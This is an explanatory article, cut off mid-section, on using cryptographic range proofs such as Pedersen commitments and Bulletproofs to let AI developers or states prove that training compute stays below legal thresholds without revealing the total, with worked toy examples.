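# Range proofs for showing that a committed compute total is below a limit

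## What does a range proof on a compute total show?

A range proof is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies between two public bounds. The prover, who knows the number, first publishes a commitment to it, which is a value that fixes the number without revealing it. The prover then computes a short proof. Anyone with the commitment, the bounds and the proof can act as the verifier and check that the number is in range, but learns nothing else about it.

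Range proofs could be useful in AI governance. Governments have begun to impose legal duties based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and an international agreement could cap that amount. A developer might then have to show a regulator, or a state might have to show a treaty partner, that a training run or a whole fleet of chips stayed under a limit. The exact total is commercially sensitive because a rival could use it to estimate roughly what the run cost and, by comparing it with the finished model's performance, judge how efficient the developer's methods are. A range proof lets the developer show that the total is no higher than the limit without revealing the total itself.

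### Compute thresholds and how regulators enforce them

Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two compute thresholds now in law. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre). The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and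 keep it secure.

In the United States, the figure in state law is ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses 10^26 FLOP, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. KPMG says that the act took effect on 1 January 2026 and that New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. An Illinois act also starts in 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical. The first compute threshold anywhere was in a federal order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which also used 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. For scale, Meta put the training of its Llama 3.1 405B model at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European figure and well under half the Californian one.

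Developers may exceed these thresholds, but they take on legal duties if they do. At present, the developers with reason to prove that a total is below 10^25 or 10^26 are those claiming that the law does not apply to their model. Only a treaty or a new statute would turn these thresholds into caps.

Enforcement relies on developers' own reports. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the compute it used and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Because the regulator can demand the figure itself, a range proof would hide nothing from it. The proof would be more useful for showing the public, competitors or a foreign government that the total is below the limit without revealing it. Checking the figure is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for two estimates, one from the hardware and its hours of use and one from the model's size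 and training data. A gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. But the two methods can differ by a factor of two anyway, and the comparison would not catch fraud, because the provider supplies the inputs to both. Usage records from cloud companies would help, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

That study does not include cryptographic proofs among its options. The American state laws don't call for one either, and no regulator appears to have said it would accept one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes California's transparency duties as "primarily developer-authored disclosures". Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight for California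 in November 2026. Both the Illinois audit and the oversight Newsom proposed rely on people inspecting records.

A range proof could support the kind of claim Anthropic made in December, when its chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He gave no totals, and readers have to take the statement on trust. The discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, soon turned to guessing which models were above 10^26 FLOP and which were below.

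That sort of trust is more limited between states. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that agreements on dangerous technologies have usually been only as credible as the inspections negotiated with them. Their counterexample is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without any verification regime.

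### Committing to a number

A commitment scheme has public parameters and a function Com, which takes a message m and a random number r and returns a commitment. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024) require two properties of the scheme in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs. The scheme is *hiding* if nobody can tell from a commitment which of two candidate messages it contains. It is *binding* if the committer cannot find two different messages that produce the same commitment. To open a commitment, the committer reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute Com(m, r) and compare. Without the random number, the scheme would not be hiding, because a verifier could commit to every plausible compute total and look for a match.

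Most range proofs use the Pedersen commitment. It needs two fixed elements, g and h, of a group with a prime number of elements, and the commitment to x with randomness r is

Com(x, r) = g^x · h^r.

Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, since g^x1 · h^r1 times g^x2 · h^r2 equals g^(x1+x2) · h^(r1+r2). If a developer publishes a commitment to the reading of each chip's counter (the register that records its operations or cycles), a verifier can multiply these commitments to get a commitment to the total without seeing any individual reading. Texts that use elliptic curves write this multiplication as addition.

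A toy example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Both g and h generate the same group of 11 elements.

- The first counter reads 3 and the developer picks r = 4. The commitment is 2^3 · 3^4 = 648, which leaves 4.
- The second counter reads 5, with r = 2. The commitment is 2^5 · 3^2 = 288, which leaves 12.
- The verifier multiplies 4 by 12 and gets 48, which leaves 2.
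- A direct commitment to the total, 8, with randomness 4 + 2 = 6, is 2^8 · 3^6 = 186,624. It also leaves 2.

The first commitment, 4, hides the reading because every number from 0 to 10 has some randomness that produces it. For example, the number 7 with randomness 9 also gives 4. Someone who sees only the 4 therefore learns nothing about the reading, however much computing power they have.

Binding is more fragile because it holds only as long as the developer cannot find that alternative randomness. In the toy group, finding it is easy, because 3 equals 2^8 modulo 23, and anyone who knows the exponent 8 can open any commitment to any number. Real groups have around 2^256 elements, and no one knows a practical way to find the exponent that links g and h. The discrete logarithm assumption is that no practical way exists.

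Exponents in the toy group wrap around at 11, so 8, 19 and −3 all give the same commitment. Exponents in real groups also wrap around, so a Pedersen commitment alone does not show that a number is small, or even positive.

### The range proof as a relation

Christ and colleagues define a range proof by what is public and what is hidden. Public are the commitment y and the bounds u and v. Hidden are the number m and the randomness r. The proof must show that

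y = Com(m, r) and u ≤ m ≤ v.

For a compute total, m is the total S, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is the limit T, all in whatever unit the parties have agreed to count in. The proof has to have three properties:

- Completeness: a prover whose number is in range, and who follows the protocol, convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: a prover who has no valid number and randomness to offer convinces the verifier only with negligible probability.
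- Zero knowledge: a simulator that does not know the secret can produce exchanges that look just like real ones, so a real exchange gives away nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

A Pedersen commitment such as 4 fits every number, so the statement "some number in the range fits this commitment" is true whatever the committed total is. The definition of soundness therefore requires a *proof of knowledge*. This means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must know a suitable m and r, in the sense that an algorithm with access to the prover's program could extract them. Because the commitment is binding, the developer can know only one way to open it, so the number in that opening is the one in range.

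A range proof guarantees only that the committed number is below the limit. It cannot show whether that number matches the compute the chips actually performed. Meters and inspectors have to check that.

Range proofs predate this application by decades. Ernest Brickell, David Chaum and two colleagues introduced the first one in 1987, as part of a protocol for revealing a secret bit by bit. Designers of electronic cash then used them to check that a payment was not negative, and designers of anonymous credentials used them to let a holder prove an age bracket without giving a birth date. Much of the recent work comes from confidential transactions in cryptocurrencies, where the ledger shows only commitments to the amounts. The sender must prove that the outputs of a payment do not exceed its inputs, and also that no output is negative, because a negative output would let the sender create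 coins from nothing. Checking a compute total is much the same, since it means comparing a sum of hidden numbers with a limit.

### Making the proof a single message

The simplest proof about a Pedersen commitment shows only that the prover knows the values inside it. It has three moves, and many range proofs build on this pattern. Take the toy commitment C = 2, which holds x = 8 with r = 6. The prover picks two fresh random numbers, a = 5 and b = 1, and sends A = g^a · h^b = 96, which reduces to 4. The verifier replies with a random challenge, c = 3. The prover returns s = a + c·x and t = b + c·r, which are 7 and 8 modulo 11. The verifier checks that g^s · h^t equals A · C^c, and both sides reduce to 9. Because a and b are random, s and t do not reveal x and r.

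The prover must choose A before learning the challenge. Someone who knew the challenge in advance could choose s and t first and work backwards to an A that fits, without knowing what the commitment holds. (The simulator in the definition of zero knowledge does this.) The *Fiat–Shamir transform* preserves this order without a live verifier. The prover computes the challenge as a hash, a scrambled digest, of the statement, the commitment and A. Changing A changes the challenge unpredictably, so the prover cannot work backwards from a known challenge.

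The resulting proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time. This is convenient for a treaty, because a dozen governments can verify the same proof without each having to question the developer. The hash has to cover the whole public statement, including the limit, because leaving parts out has made forgery possible in real systems. The security argument also relies on the idealised assumption that the hash function's outputs are truly random.

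### SNARKs, setup and cost

A developer can also do the range check inside a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short proof that a whole computation ran correctly. The prover writes the computation as a circuit, a list of equations called constraints, and the number of constraints largely determines how long the proof takes to make. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose attaching a counter of cumulative FLOP to the proof of each training step. The circuit would add the step's operations to the counter and check the result against a maximum declared before training, which takes one addition and one comparison per step. The counter is public in their design, however, so the proof hides the model's architecture but not the total. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, as of June 2026.

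Some of these systems need a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates the public parameters from a secret random value. Anyone who kept that value could forge proofs. One common form publishes a series of group elements computed from the powers of a secret number τ. Several parties can run the setup jointly in a *ceremony*, and in the usual designs it is safe if at least one participant destroys their share. A *transparent* setup, which not every construction allows, has no such secret. For instance, the Pedersen elements g and h can come from hashing a public phrase, so nobody knows the exponent that links them. Rival states would have to agree on who takes part in a ceremony, but each could regenerate transparent parameters on its own.

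Range proofs can be compared by proof size, prover time, verifier time, the kind of setup they need, and the mathematical assumption on which their soundness rests. Proof size is the number of group elements and field elements (the numbers that circuits calculate with) in the proof, each about 32 bytes on common elliptic curves. Prover time and verifier time are the work of making and checking the proof. A large quantum computer would break some of the assumptions, such as the discrete logarithm assumption. Christ and colleagues note that blockchain designers care most about proof size and verifier time, because users pay for storage and for every validator's computation. These two measures matter less to a developer who files one proof for a training run of several months, but more when thousands of chips each have a counter.

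## How does "total below the limit" become a range statement?

Most range proofs show that a committed number is at least 0 and less than 2^n, so it fits in n bits. A limit such as 10^25 FLOP is not a power of two, and the total is a sum of readings from many counters, but the verifier can still get a statement of this form with one subtraction.

### From the total to the margin

The margin is the limit minus the total, T − S. The total is within the limit exactly when the margin is not negative. Because a verifier can divide Pedersen commitments as well as multiply them, it can compute a commitment to the margin by itself:

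1. The verifier multiplies the commitments to the readings. The result is C = g^S · h^R, where R is the sum of the random numbers used in them.
2. The verifier computes g^T from the public limit. This is a commitment to T with randomness 0.
3. The verifier divides g^T by C and gets g^(T−S) · h^(−R), a commitment to the margin with randomness −R.
4. The developer, who knows S and R, proves that the number in this last commitment lies in [0, 2^n). The width n must be large enough that 2^n exceeds T, so that even a developer who used no compute could make the proof.

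In the toy group from the previous section, the commitments to readings of 3 and 5 multiplied to 2, which is a commitment to their total, 8. Suppose the limit is 10. The verifier divides g^10 by the commitment to the total. Here g^10 = 1,024 ≡ 12 (mod 23), and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 12, because 2 · 12 = 24 ≡ 1. The result is 12 · 12 = 144 ≡ 6. A direct commitment to the margin, 2, with randomness −6 (or 5, modulo 11) gives the same value, since 2^2 · 3^5 = 972 ≡ 6.

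The verifier does the subtraction because a developer who supplied the commitment to the margin could put any number in it, and would have to prove separately that it matched the total. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015), a scheme for bitcoin exchanges to prove that they can pay their customers, uses this longer method. An exchange with a surplus commits to the surplus, gives a range proof for it, and then shows that assets minus debts minus surplus is zero.

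*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system that uses the subtraction. A trading agent shows that a client's order is under a cap of $10 million, or 10^9 cents, without revealing the amount. In the example, the order is for $7.35 million, so the margin is 265 million cents, which fits in 32 bits. An order for $12.5 million would have a margin of −250 million cents. The group would store that as a 76-digit number, which is too large for a 32-bit range proof.

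The agent also has to prove that the order lies in [0, 2^32). Otherwise, the proof on the margin would allow an "order" as low as −3.3 billion cents, since 2^32 is about 4.3 billion. A developer who commits only to a grand total needs this extra proof too, but it is unnecessary when the total is a sum of readings already known to be non-negative.

The parties should agree on n in advance. If the developer could choose it, a narrow range would reveal how close the total was to the limit. For example, a proof that the margin is below 2^60 shows that the total is within about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP of the limit.

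### Strict limits and two-sided intervals

The EU's threshold covers training compute "greater than" 10^25 FLOP, so a model at exactly 10^25 is outside it and a margin of 0 is acceptable. If a rule required the total to be *less than* T, the verifier would start from T − 1, since for whole numbers S < T means S ≤ T − 1. The two versions differ by one FLOP, which has no practical effect on who complies because, as Erben and colleagues stress, every method of measuring training compute gives only an approximation. The prover and verifier still have to use the same version, or a valid proof will fail.

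A developer may also want to prove that a total lies between two limits. For example, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but no more than 10^26 would be above the European threshold without exceeding the Californian one. In the general method given by Christ and colleagues, the prover shows that a number z lies in [u, v] by showing that z − u and v − z both lie in the standard range. In this example, u is 10^25 + 1 and v is 10^26, and the verifier computes the commitments to z − u and v − z from the commitment to the total.

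The prover can combine the two checks into one by showing that (z − u)(v − z) is not negative, but only if the commitment scheme binds the prover to the integer itself. A Pedersen commitment binds the prover only to a remainder, which also causes a more serious problem when a verifier adds readings together.

### How a negative reading can hide real use

Exponents in real groups wrap around just as they do in the toy group. Gopalakrishna's system uses the group ristretto255, which de Valence, Grigg and colleagues specify in *RFC 9496*. This group has p elements, where p is a prime just above 2^252, so a commitment to −1 is also a commitment to p − 1.

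Maxwell's *Confidential Transactions* gives a numerical example of the fraud that range proofs prevent in payments. Someone spends two coins of value 1 and creates two outputs, worth −5 and 7. The inputs and outputs have equal totals ((1 + 1) − (−5 + 7) = 0), but the spender discards the −5 and keeps the 7.

An operator could hide compute in the same way. Suppose numbers wrap around at 101, the limit is 20, and the verifier asks for a proof that the margin lies in [0, 32).

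| Committed readings | Sum modulo 101 | Margin modulo 101 | Does the proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 15 | 5 | Yes, correctly |
| 15 and 12 | 27 | 94 | No, correctly |
| 15, 12 and 91 | 17 | 3 | Yes, wrongly |
| 15, seven times | 4 | 16 | Yes, wrongly |

The reading of 91 acts as −10, because 91 and −10 leave the same remainder when divided by 101. It cancels 10 of the 27 units the other two chips used, so the total comes out as 17. In the last row, every reading is small and accurate, but the sum is 105, which wraps around to 4.

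Two things therefore have to hold: each reading must lie in a known range of small, non-negative numbers, and there must not be so many readings that their sum wraps around. Suppose there are N readings, each in [0, B). If the total exceeds the limit, the margin is negative and the group stores it as p − (S − T). The excess, S − T, is less than N · B, so the stored number is greater than p − N · B. The range proof is certain to fail if that is at least 2^n. The condition is therefore

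N · B + 2^n ≤ p.

When this condition holds, the sum is a true integer, and an accepted proof on the margin means that this integer is at most T. In the small example, three readings below 16 and a 5-bit margin give 48 + 32 = 80, which is under 101. Seven such readings give 112 + 32 = 144, which exceeds 101, so the condition fails.

In a group of realistic size, the number of readings is too small in practice to make the total overflow. A billion readings of 96 bits each add up to less than 2^126, far below 2^252. Dagher and colleagues do a similar calculation for bitcoin balances. Each balance is at most 2^51 of the smallest currency unit and their group has about 2^256 elements, so the sum cannot overflow with fewer than 2^205 accounts. Overflow can be a practical concern in SNARKs that calculate modulo a much smaller prime, where even the limit may not fit. The harder task is making sure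 that every reading is in range.

Once every reading is in range, subtotals need no proofs of their own. Maxwell notes that a payment that merges several hidden amounts into one output needs no range proof, because the inputs were already in range. By the same logic, a verifier can add up the readings for a rack, a building and a whole fleet, and ask for only one further proof, on the final margin.

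### Who makes the commitments

How many range proofs a developer has to make depends on who commits to the readings.

If the chip makes the commitment, its firmware reads the counter, picks a random number, computes the commitment and signs it together with the chip's identity and the time. The chip publishes the signed commitment and privately gives the operator the reading and the random number, which the operator needs to know S and R. A 64-bit counter can only hold a number from 0 to 2^64 − 1. If the verifier trusts the chip, a valid signature therefore shows that the reading is in range, and the developer needs only one range proof, on the margin. Gopalakrishna prefers this kind of arrangement, in which the prover sits next to the data source and the source signs the commitment.

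If the operator's own software makes the commitments instead, the verifier has no such assurance, so the operator has to give a range proof for each reading as well as for the margin.

An operator can still commit to a false small number, but range proofs limit how much compute each false reading can hide. Without them, a single negative reading can cancel the compute of the whole fleet, and an inspector could compare the other 99,999 of 100,000 commitments with the chips' real counters and find nothing wrong. Range proofs make 0 the lowest possible reading, so a false reading can hide only its own chip's compute. If the chips all did about the same amount of work, an operator who wanted to hide half of the total would have to falsify at least half of the readings. An inspector who checked ten chips at random would then have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all the false ones.

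The bitcoin scheme relies on the same idea. An exchange can add fake customers to its list, but because every balance comes with a range proof, the fakes can only increase its apparent debts. Real customers can check that their own balances are on the list, and the exchange can't predict which of them will.

A fleet of 100,000 chips with 10,000 readings each would need a billion proofs, so it is attractive to aggregate them or to commit only once per chip.

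### Start and end readings

A counter usually runs for the life of a chip, but a limit applies to one training run or one year, so the compute used in that period is the end reading minus the start reading. The verifier can divide the commitment to the end reading by the commitment to the start reading to get a commitment to the difference. Readings in between cancel out, so the use from January to February plus the use from February to March is the March reading minus the January reading.

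This subtraction can reintroduce negative numbers even when the chip reports its counter correctly. Suppose a counter shows 900 at the start, runs to 1,000, resets to 0 after a power failure, and shows 100 at the end. The chip has done 200 units of work, but the end reading minus the start reading is −800. Adding −800 to the fleet's total would hide 800 units of work by other chips. Trusted signatures on the two readings do not prevent this, since both readings are accurate.

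The verifier can ask for a range proof on each difference, and that proof would fail here. Alternatively, the hardware can label its readings so that nobody subtracts across a reset. *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal for secure devices that monitor AI chips, uses such labels (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Each time a chip starts up, the device creates a new session identifier and a counter that begins at 0. The total for the period is then a sum over sessions, and sessions that start within the period need no subtraction.

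Counters can also overflow. A 64-bit register holds values up to about 1.8 × 10^19. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, at close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a 64-bit register that counted individual FLOP would return to 0 after about five hours. Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes, or 96 bits, per count, which would be enough for about 2.5 million years at the same speed.

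### Bit widths, units and rounding

The same arithmetic determines how wide the range proof must be. A margin of up to 10^25 needs 84 bits, because 2^83 is about 9.7 × 10^24, just under 10^25. A margin of up to 10^26 needs 87 bits.

Common software does not support ranges that large. The range-proof module of the blockchain Sui accepts only widths of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. Aptos' *ristretto255 bulletproofs*, the documentation for a similar module on another blockchain, gives [0, 2^64) as the largest range. These libraries handle amounts of money, for which 64 bits is enough.

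The developer can split the margin into a low part of 64 bits and a high part of up to 64 more, commit to each part, and prove that each is in range. The verifier raises the commitment to the high part to the power 2^64, multiplies it by the commitment to the low part, and checks that the result matches the commitment to the margin. This keeps the count exact but requires two range proofs.

Counting in larger units is simpler. In units of 10^9 FLOP, a limit of 10^25 FLOP becomes 10^16 and needs 54 bits, and a limit of 10^26 becomes 10^17 and needs 57. Both fit in a 64-bit proof, which can handle limits up to about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. An H100 at its peak performs 10^9 FLOP in about a microsecond. Maxwell's 32-bit proof similarly covers amounts up to about 43 bitcoin in steps of 10^-8 bitcoin, or up to about 429 in steps of 10^-7.

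Using larger units means that each chip must round its reading. If chips round up, the committed total is never below the true one, so a proof that the committed total is within the limit also holds for the true total. If chips rounded down, a developer slightly above the limit could pass.

Rounding up adds less than one unit, or 10^9 FLOP, per reading. With 100,000 chips and 10,000 readings from each, there are 10^9 readings, so rounding adds at most 10^18 FLOP. That is one ten-millionth of the 10^25 limit, or about 17 minutes of work for one H100 at its peak. A developer whose true total is below the limit could fail only if that total is within 10^18 FLOP of the limit.

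Even this error is avoidable. If a chip keeps the remainder in its register instead of discarding it after each reading, it loses less than one unit over the whole session, however many readings it gives. The developer then rounds once per session instead of 10,000 times per chip.

### Cycles and number formats

Chips may not count FLOP. Petrie and Aarne list hardware performance counters as one possible source of FLOP counts. They also say a monitoring device could probably measure clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, without changes to the developer's code.

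A chip's cycle count gives an upper bound on its FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a clock that ticks 2 billion times per second can do at most 500,000 FLOP per cycle, so its total FLOP is at most 500,000 times its cycle count. The bound is loose because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Erben and colleagues say that language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. At 40%, a training run would reach a 10^25 FLOP limit, as measured by cycles, after 4 × 10^24 actual FLOP. A regulator who wanted to count cycles would have to set a higher limit or write the limit in cycles.

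The verifier can multiply a committed reading by any public weight w without learning the reading. If C is a commitment to x with randomness r, then C^w is a commitment to w · x with randomness w · r. Dagher and colleagues suggest the same multiplication for exchanges that guarantee only a fraction of some customers' balances.

Weights are useful because chips are faster with some number formats than with others. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations per second. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every operation equally whatever its format, so FLOP counters need no weights, but cycle counters do because the number of operations per cycle depends on the format. Suppose the example chip has spent 600 cycles on 16-bit arithmetic, at up to 500,000 FLOP per cycle, and 200 cycles on 8-bit arithmetic, at up to 1,000,000 FLOP per cycle. If it has a separate register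 for each format, the weighted total is 3 × 10^8 + 2 × 10^8 = 5 × 10^8 FLOP.

If the chip has only one register, the verifier sees a commitment to 800 cycles and can't tell which formats were used. For hardware that runs different formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format as a conservative baseline. That would give 8 × 10^8 FLOP here, 60% more than the total with separate registers.

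Weights have to be non-negative whole numbers, since a negative weight would turn an honest reading into a negative one. For a weight such as 1.5, the parties can double all the weights and the limit. Large weights also bring the sum closer to wrapping around, so the sum of all the weights replaces N in the condition above.

### From readings to a total in the FlexHEG design

So far the total has been a sum over a known list of chips. For a limit on one training run, someone also has to work out which chips, and which of their operations, contributed to the model. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this in hardware. Their device, called an Interlock, sits on the path of all data entering or leaving an accelerator (an AI chip) and keeps a log of FLOP counts, with one entry for each source.

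1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. The Interlock creates a session identifier and sets its FLOP count to 0.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the Interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sources that are new to it. For sources it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, for a total of 5,000. With the log, A has one entry of 2,000 for itself and another of 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

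A log with a million sources takes up only roughly 30 megabytes, with 16 bytes for an identifier, 12 for a count, and 32-byte fingerprints of any data from outside the cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a companion report, calls the information attached to each result a "receipt". Tracing the receipts back to the randomly initialised model gives the total for the final weights.

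The resulting count includes every operation that could have influenced the final data. It excludes work whose results no chip passed on, such as failed attempts at generating training examples. This roughly agrees with Erben and colleagues, who would exclude failed experiments.

Petrie and Aarne's design attaches the detailed log to exported data in a signed certificate, so anyone who reads the certificate learns the total. To hide the total, the Interlock could add up the final log and sign a Pedersen commitment to the sum. It would have to merge the logs first, because Pedersen commitments let hidden numbers be added but don't let anyone pick the larger of two. Alternatively, each Interlock could sign sequentially numbered commitments to its own readings. Since a counter only goes up within a session, the verifier could keep the latest commitment from each session, multiply these together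 and ask for one range proof on the margin between the total and the limit.

However, the hardware may make the range proof unnecessary. Petrie and Aarne point out that the monitoring device could sign a certificate that a guarantee has been met. A device that has both the total and the limit can compare them directly. A range proof is more useful when no single device has the total, as with a fleet spread over several data centres, or when a regulator sets a new limit after the devices have signed their readings.

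## How does a Bulletproof show that a hidden number is in range?

Bulletproofs are the most widely used range proofs, according to Christ and colleagues. Benedikt Bünz, Jonathan Bootle and four others, including Maxwell, introduced them in 2017 to shrink the proofs in confidential bitcoin payments. They cut the proof size from over 10 kilobytes to under 1 kilobyte, according to *Bulletproofs*, the project's Stanford University web page.

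For a compute limit, the hidden number is the margin, v. The verifier has already computed a commitment to it, V = g^v · h^γ, from the public limit and the committed readings. The developer knows v and γ and must show that v lies in [0, 2^n).

The developer writes v as n bits and proves that each one is 0 or 1, which shows that v is between 0 and 2^n − 1. Christ and colleagues note that if the developer commits to each bit separately, the proof grows at least in proportion to n. In a Bulletproof, the developer instead commits to all the bits in one group element, and the verifier checks them with one equation.

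### Three conditions on the bits

Suppose the limit is 15 units and the developer used 4, so the margin is 11 and n = 4 bits are enough. Since 11 is 1 + 2 + 8, its list of bits, lowest first, is a_L = (1, 1, 0, 1). The developer subtracts 1 from every entry to make a second list, a_R = (0, 0, −1, 0).

Two operations on lists appear throughout the protocol. The entrywise product a ∘ b multiplies matching entries and leaves them as a list. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. With 2^n standing for the list (1, 2, 4, …, 2^(n−1)), docs.rs' *bulletproofs 5.0.0*, the notes to a programming library, gives three conditions:

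1. ⟨a_L, 2^n⟩ = v, so the bits add up to the hidden number.
2. a_L ∘ a_R = 0, so in every position at least one of the two entries is zero.
3. a_L − 1 − a_R = 0, so a_R really is a_L with 1 subtracted from each entry.

The second and third conditions together mean that every entry b of a_L satisfies b · (b − 1) = 0. The group has a prime number of elements, and modulo a prime only 0 and 1 satisfy this. (Modulo 6, the number 3 would too, since 3 · 2 = 6.)

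The developer commits to both lists at once with

A = h^α · G^a_L · H^a_R.

Here α is random, and G and H are each lists of n fixed group elements. G^a_L means raising each element of G to the matching entry of a_L and multiplying the results. A is a Pedersen commitment to 2n hidden numbers instead of one, but it is still a single group element of about 32 bytes.

### Combining the conditions into one equation

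The three conditions amount to 2n + 1 equations. To combine them, the verifier sends two random challenges, y and z, after receiving A.

The first challenge turns a list of equations into one. Let y^n be the list (1, y, y², …, y^(n−1)). If a list b contains only zeros, ⟨b, y^n⟩ is zero for every y. If b has a nonzero entry, ⟨b, y^n⟩ is a nonzero polynomial in y, and at most n − 1 values of y make it zero. The second challenge combines the three resulting equations in the same way, by giving each a different power of z:

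z² · ⟨a_L, 2^n⟩ + z · ⟨a_L − 1 − a_R, y^n⟩ + ⟨a_L, a_R ∘ y^n⟩ = z² · v.

The developer will later prove a statement about a single inner product, so the protocol rearranges this equation until a_L appears only on the left of the inner product and a_R only on the right. This takes two steps. The first collects every term containing a_L. The second adds the same public quantity to both sides, so that what remains factors into one product. The result is

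⟨a_L − z·1, y^n ∘ (a_R + z·1) + z²·2^n⟩ = z²·v + δ(y, z),

where 1 stands for a list of ones and

δ(y, z) = (z − z²) · ⟨1, y^n⟩ − z³ · ⟨1, 2^n⟩.

The verifier can compute δ by itself because δ contains no secret values. With y = 3 and z = 2, the example works out as follows.

| | 1s place | 2s place | 4s place | 8s place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_L | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a_R | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Powers of y | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
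| Left list, a_L − 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Right list | 6 | 14 | 25 | 86 |
| Left × right | −6 | −14 | −50 | −86 |

The 25 in the right list, for example, is 9 · (−1 + 2) + 4 · 4. The last row adds up to −156. On the other side of the equation, the powers of y add up to 40 and the powers of two add up to 15, so δ = (2 − 4) · 40 − 8 · 15 = −200. Since z²·v = 4 · 11 = 44, this side is also 44 − 200 = −156.

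Now suppose the developer used 16 units, one over the limit. The margin is −1, which no list of zeros and ones can produce. The developer could try a_L = (1, −1, 0, 0), since 1 − 2 = −1, with the matching a_R = (0, −2, −1, −1). The left side of the equation is then −198 and the right side is −204, so the proof fails.

A developer who knew in advance that y would be 3 and z would be 2 could choose false lists that satisfy the equation. Changing the first entry of a_R from 0 to 6 breaks the third condition, but it also lowers the left side by 6, which makes the equation hold. The same lists fail for other challenges, such as y = 5 and z = 2, where the left side is −432 and the right side is −436. The developer therefore has to send A before learning y and z. For n = 64 in a group with about 2^252 elements, the probability that false lists satisfy the equation for a random y and z is at most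 64 in 2^252, or about 1 in 2^246.

### Hiding the lists

The developer can't simply send the left and right lists. The verifier would only need to add z to each entry of the left list to read off the bits of the margin. The developer therefore masks them with two lists of random numbers, s_L and s_R. It commits to these in a second group element, S = h^ρ · G^s_L · H^s_R, which it sends together with A before seeing y and z. (The letter is standard and has nothing to do with the total.)

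The masks enter the equation through a variable X:

l(X) = (a_L − z·1) + s_L·X

r(X) = y^n ∘ (a_R + z·1 + s_R·X) + z²·2^n

At X = 0, these are the unmasked lists. At any other value, the random numbers cover every entry. Their inner product is an ordinary quadratic,

t(X) = ⟨l(X), r(X)⟩ = t0 + t1·X + t2·X²,

and its constant term t0 is the inner product of the unmasked lists. The developer therefore has to prove that t0 equals z²·v + δ(y, z), and it can do so by revealing l, r and t at one random point other than zero.

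In the example, suppose the masks are s_L = (2, 1, 3, 1) and s_R = (1, 2, 1, 1). (Real masks are random numbers of around 250 bits.) Then t(X) = −156 + 135·X + 62·X². If the verifier picks the point x = 5, the masked lists are l = (9, 4, 13, 4) and r = (11, 44, 70, 221). Their inner product is 2,069, which equals t(5) = −156 + 675 + 1,550.

One answer like this reveals nothing about the bits, but a second answer with the same masks would reveal all of them. If the developer also answered x = 6, the left list would be (11, 5, 16, 5). Subtracting the list for x = 5 gives (2, 1, 3, 1), which is s_L, and removing the mask gives back (1, 1, 0, 1). The proof of soundness uses this fact. An algorithm that can rewind the prover's program and run it again with a different x can extract the bits, so a prover who can reliably answer must know them. A developer must pick fresh masks for every proof,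 because reusing them could expose the margin.

### The messages and the final checks

Before the verifier picks x, the developer has to fix the two other coefficients of the quadratic. It sends Pedersen commitments to them, T1 = g^t1 · h^τ1 and T2 = g^t2 · h^τ2. (These letters are standard too and have nothing to do with the limit.) The whole exchange runs as follows:

1. The developer sends A and S.
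2. The verifier sends y and z.
3. The developer sends T1 and T2.
4. The verifier sends x.
5. The developer sends three numbers: t̂, the value of t(x); τ_x = z²·γ + x·τ1 + x²·τ2, which combines the randomness in V, T1 and T2; and μ = α + x·ρ, which combines the randomness in A and S.
6. The developer proves that t̂ is the inner product of l(x) and r(x).

In practice, the Fiat–Shamir transform turns this exchange into a single message, with V among the values hashed.

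The verifier first checks that the quadratic has the right constant term:

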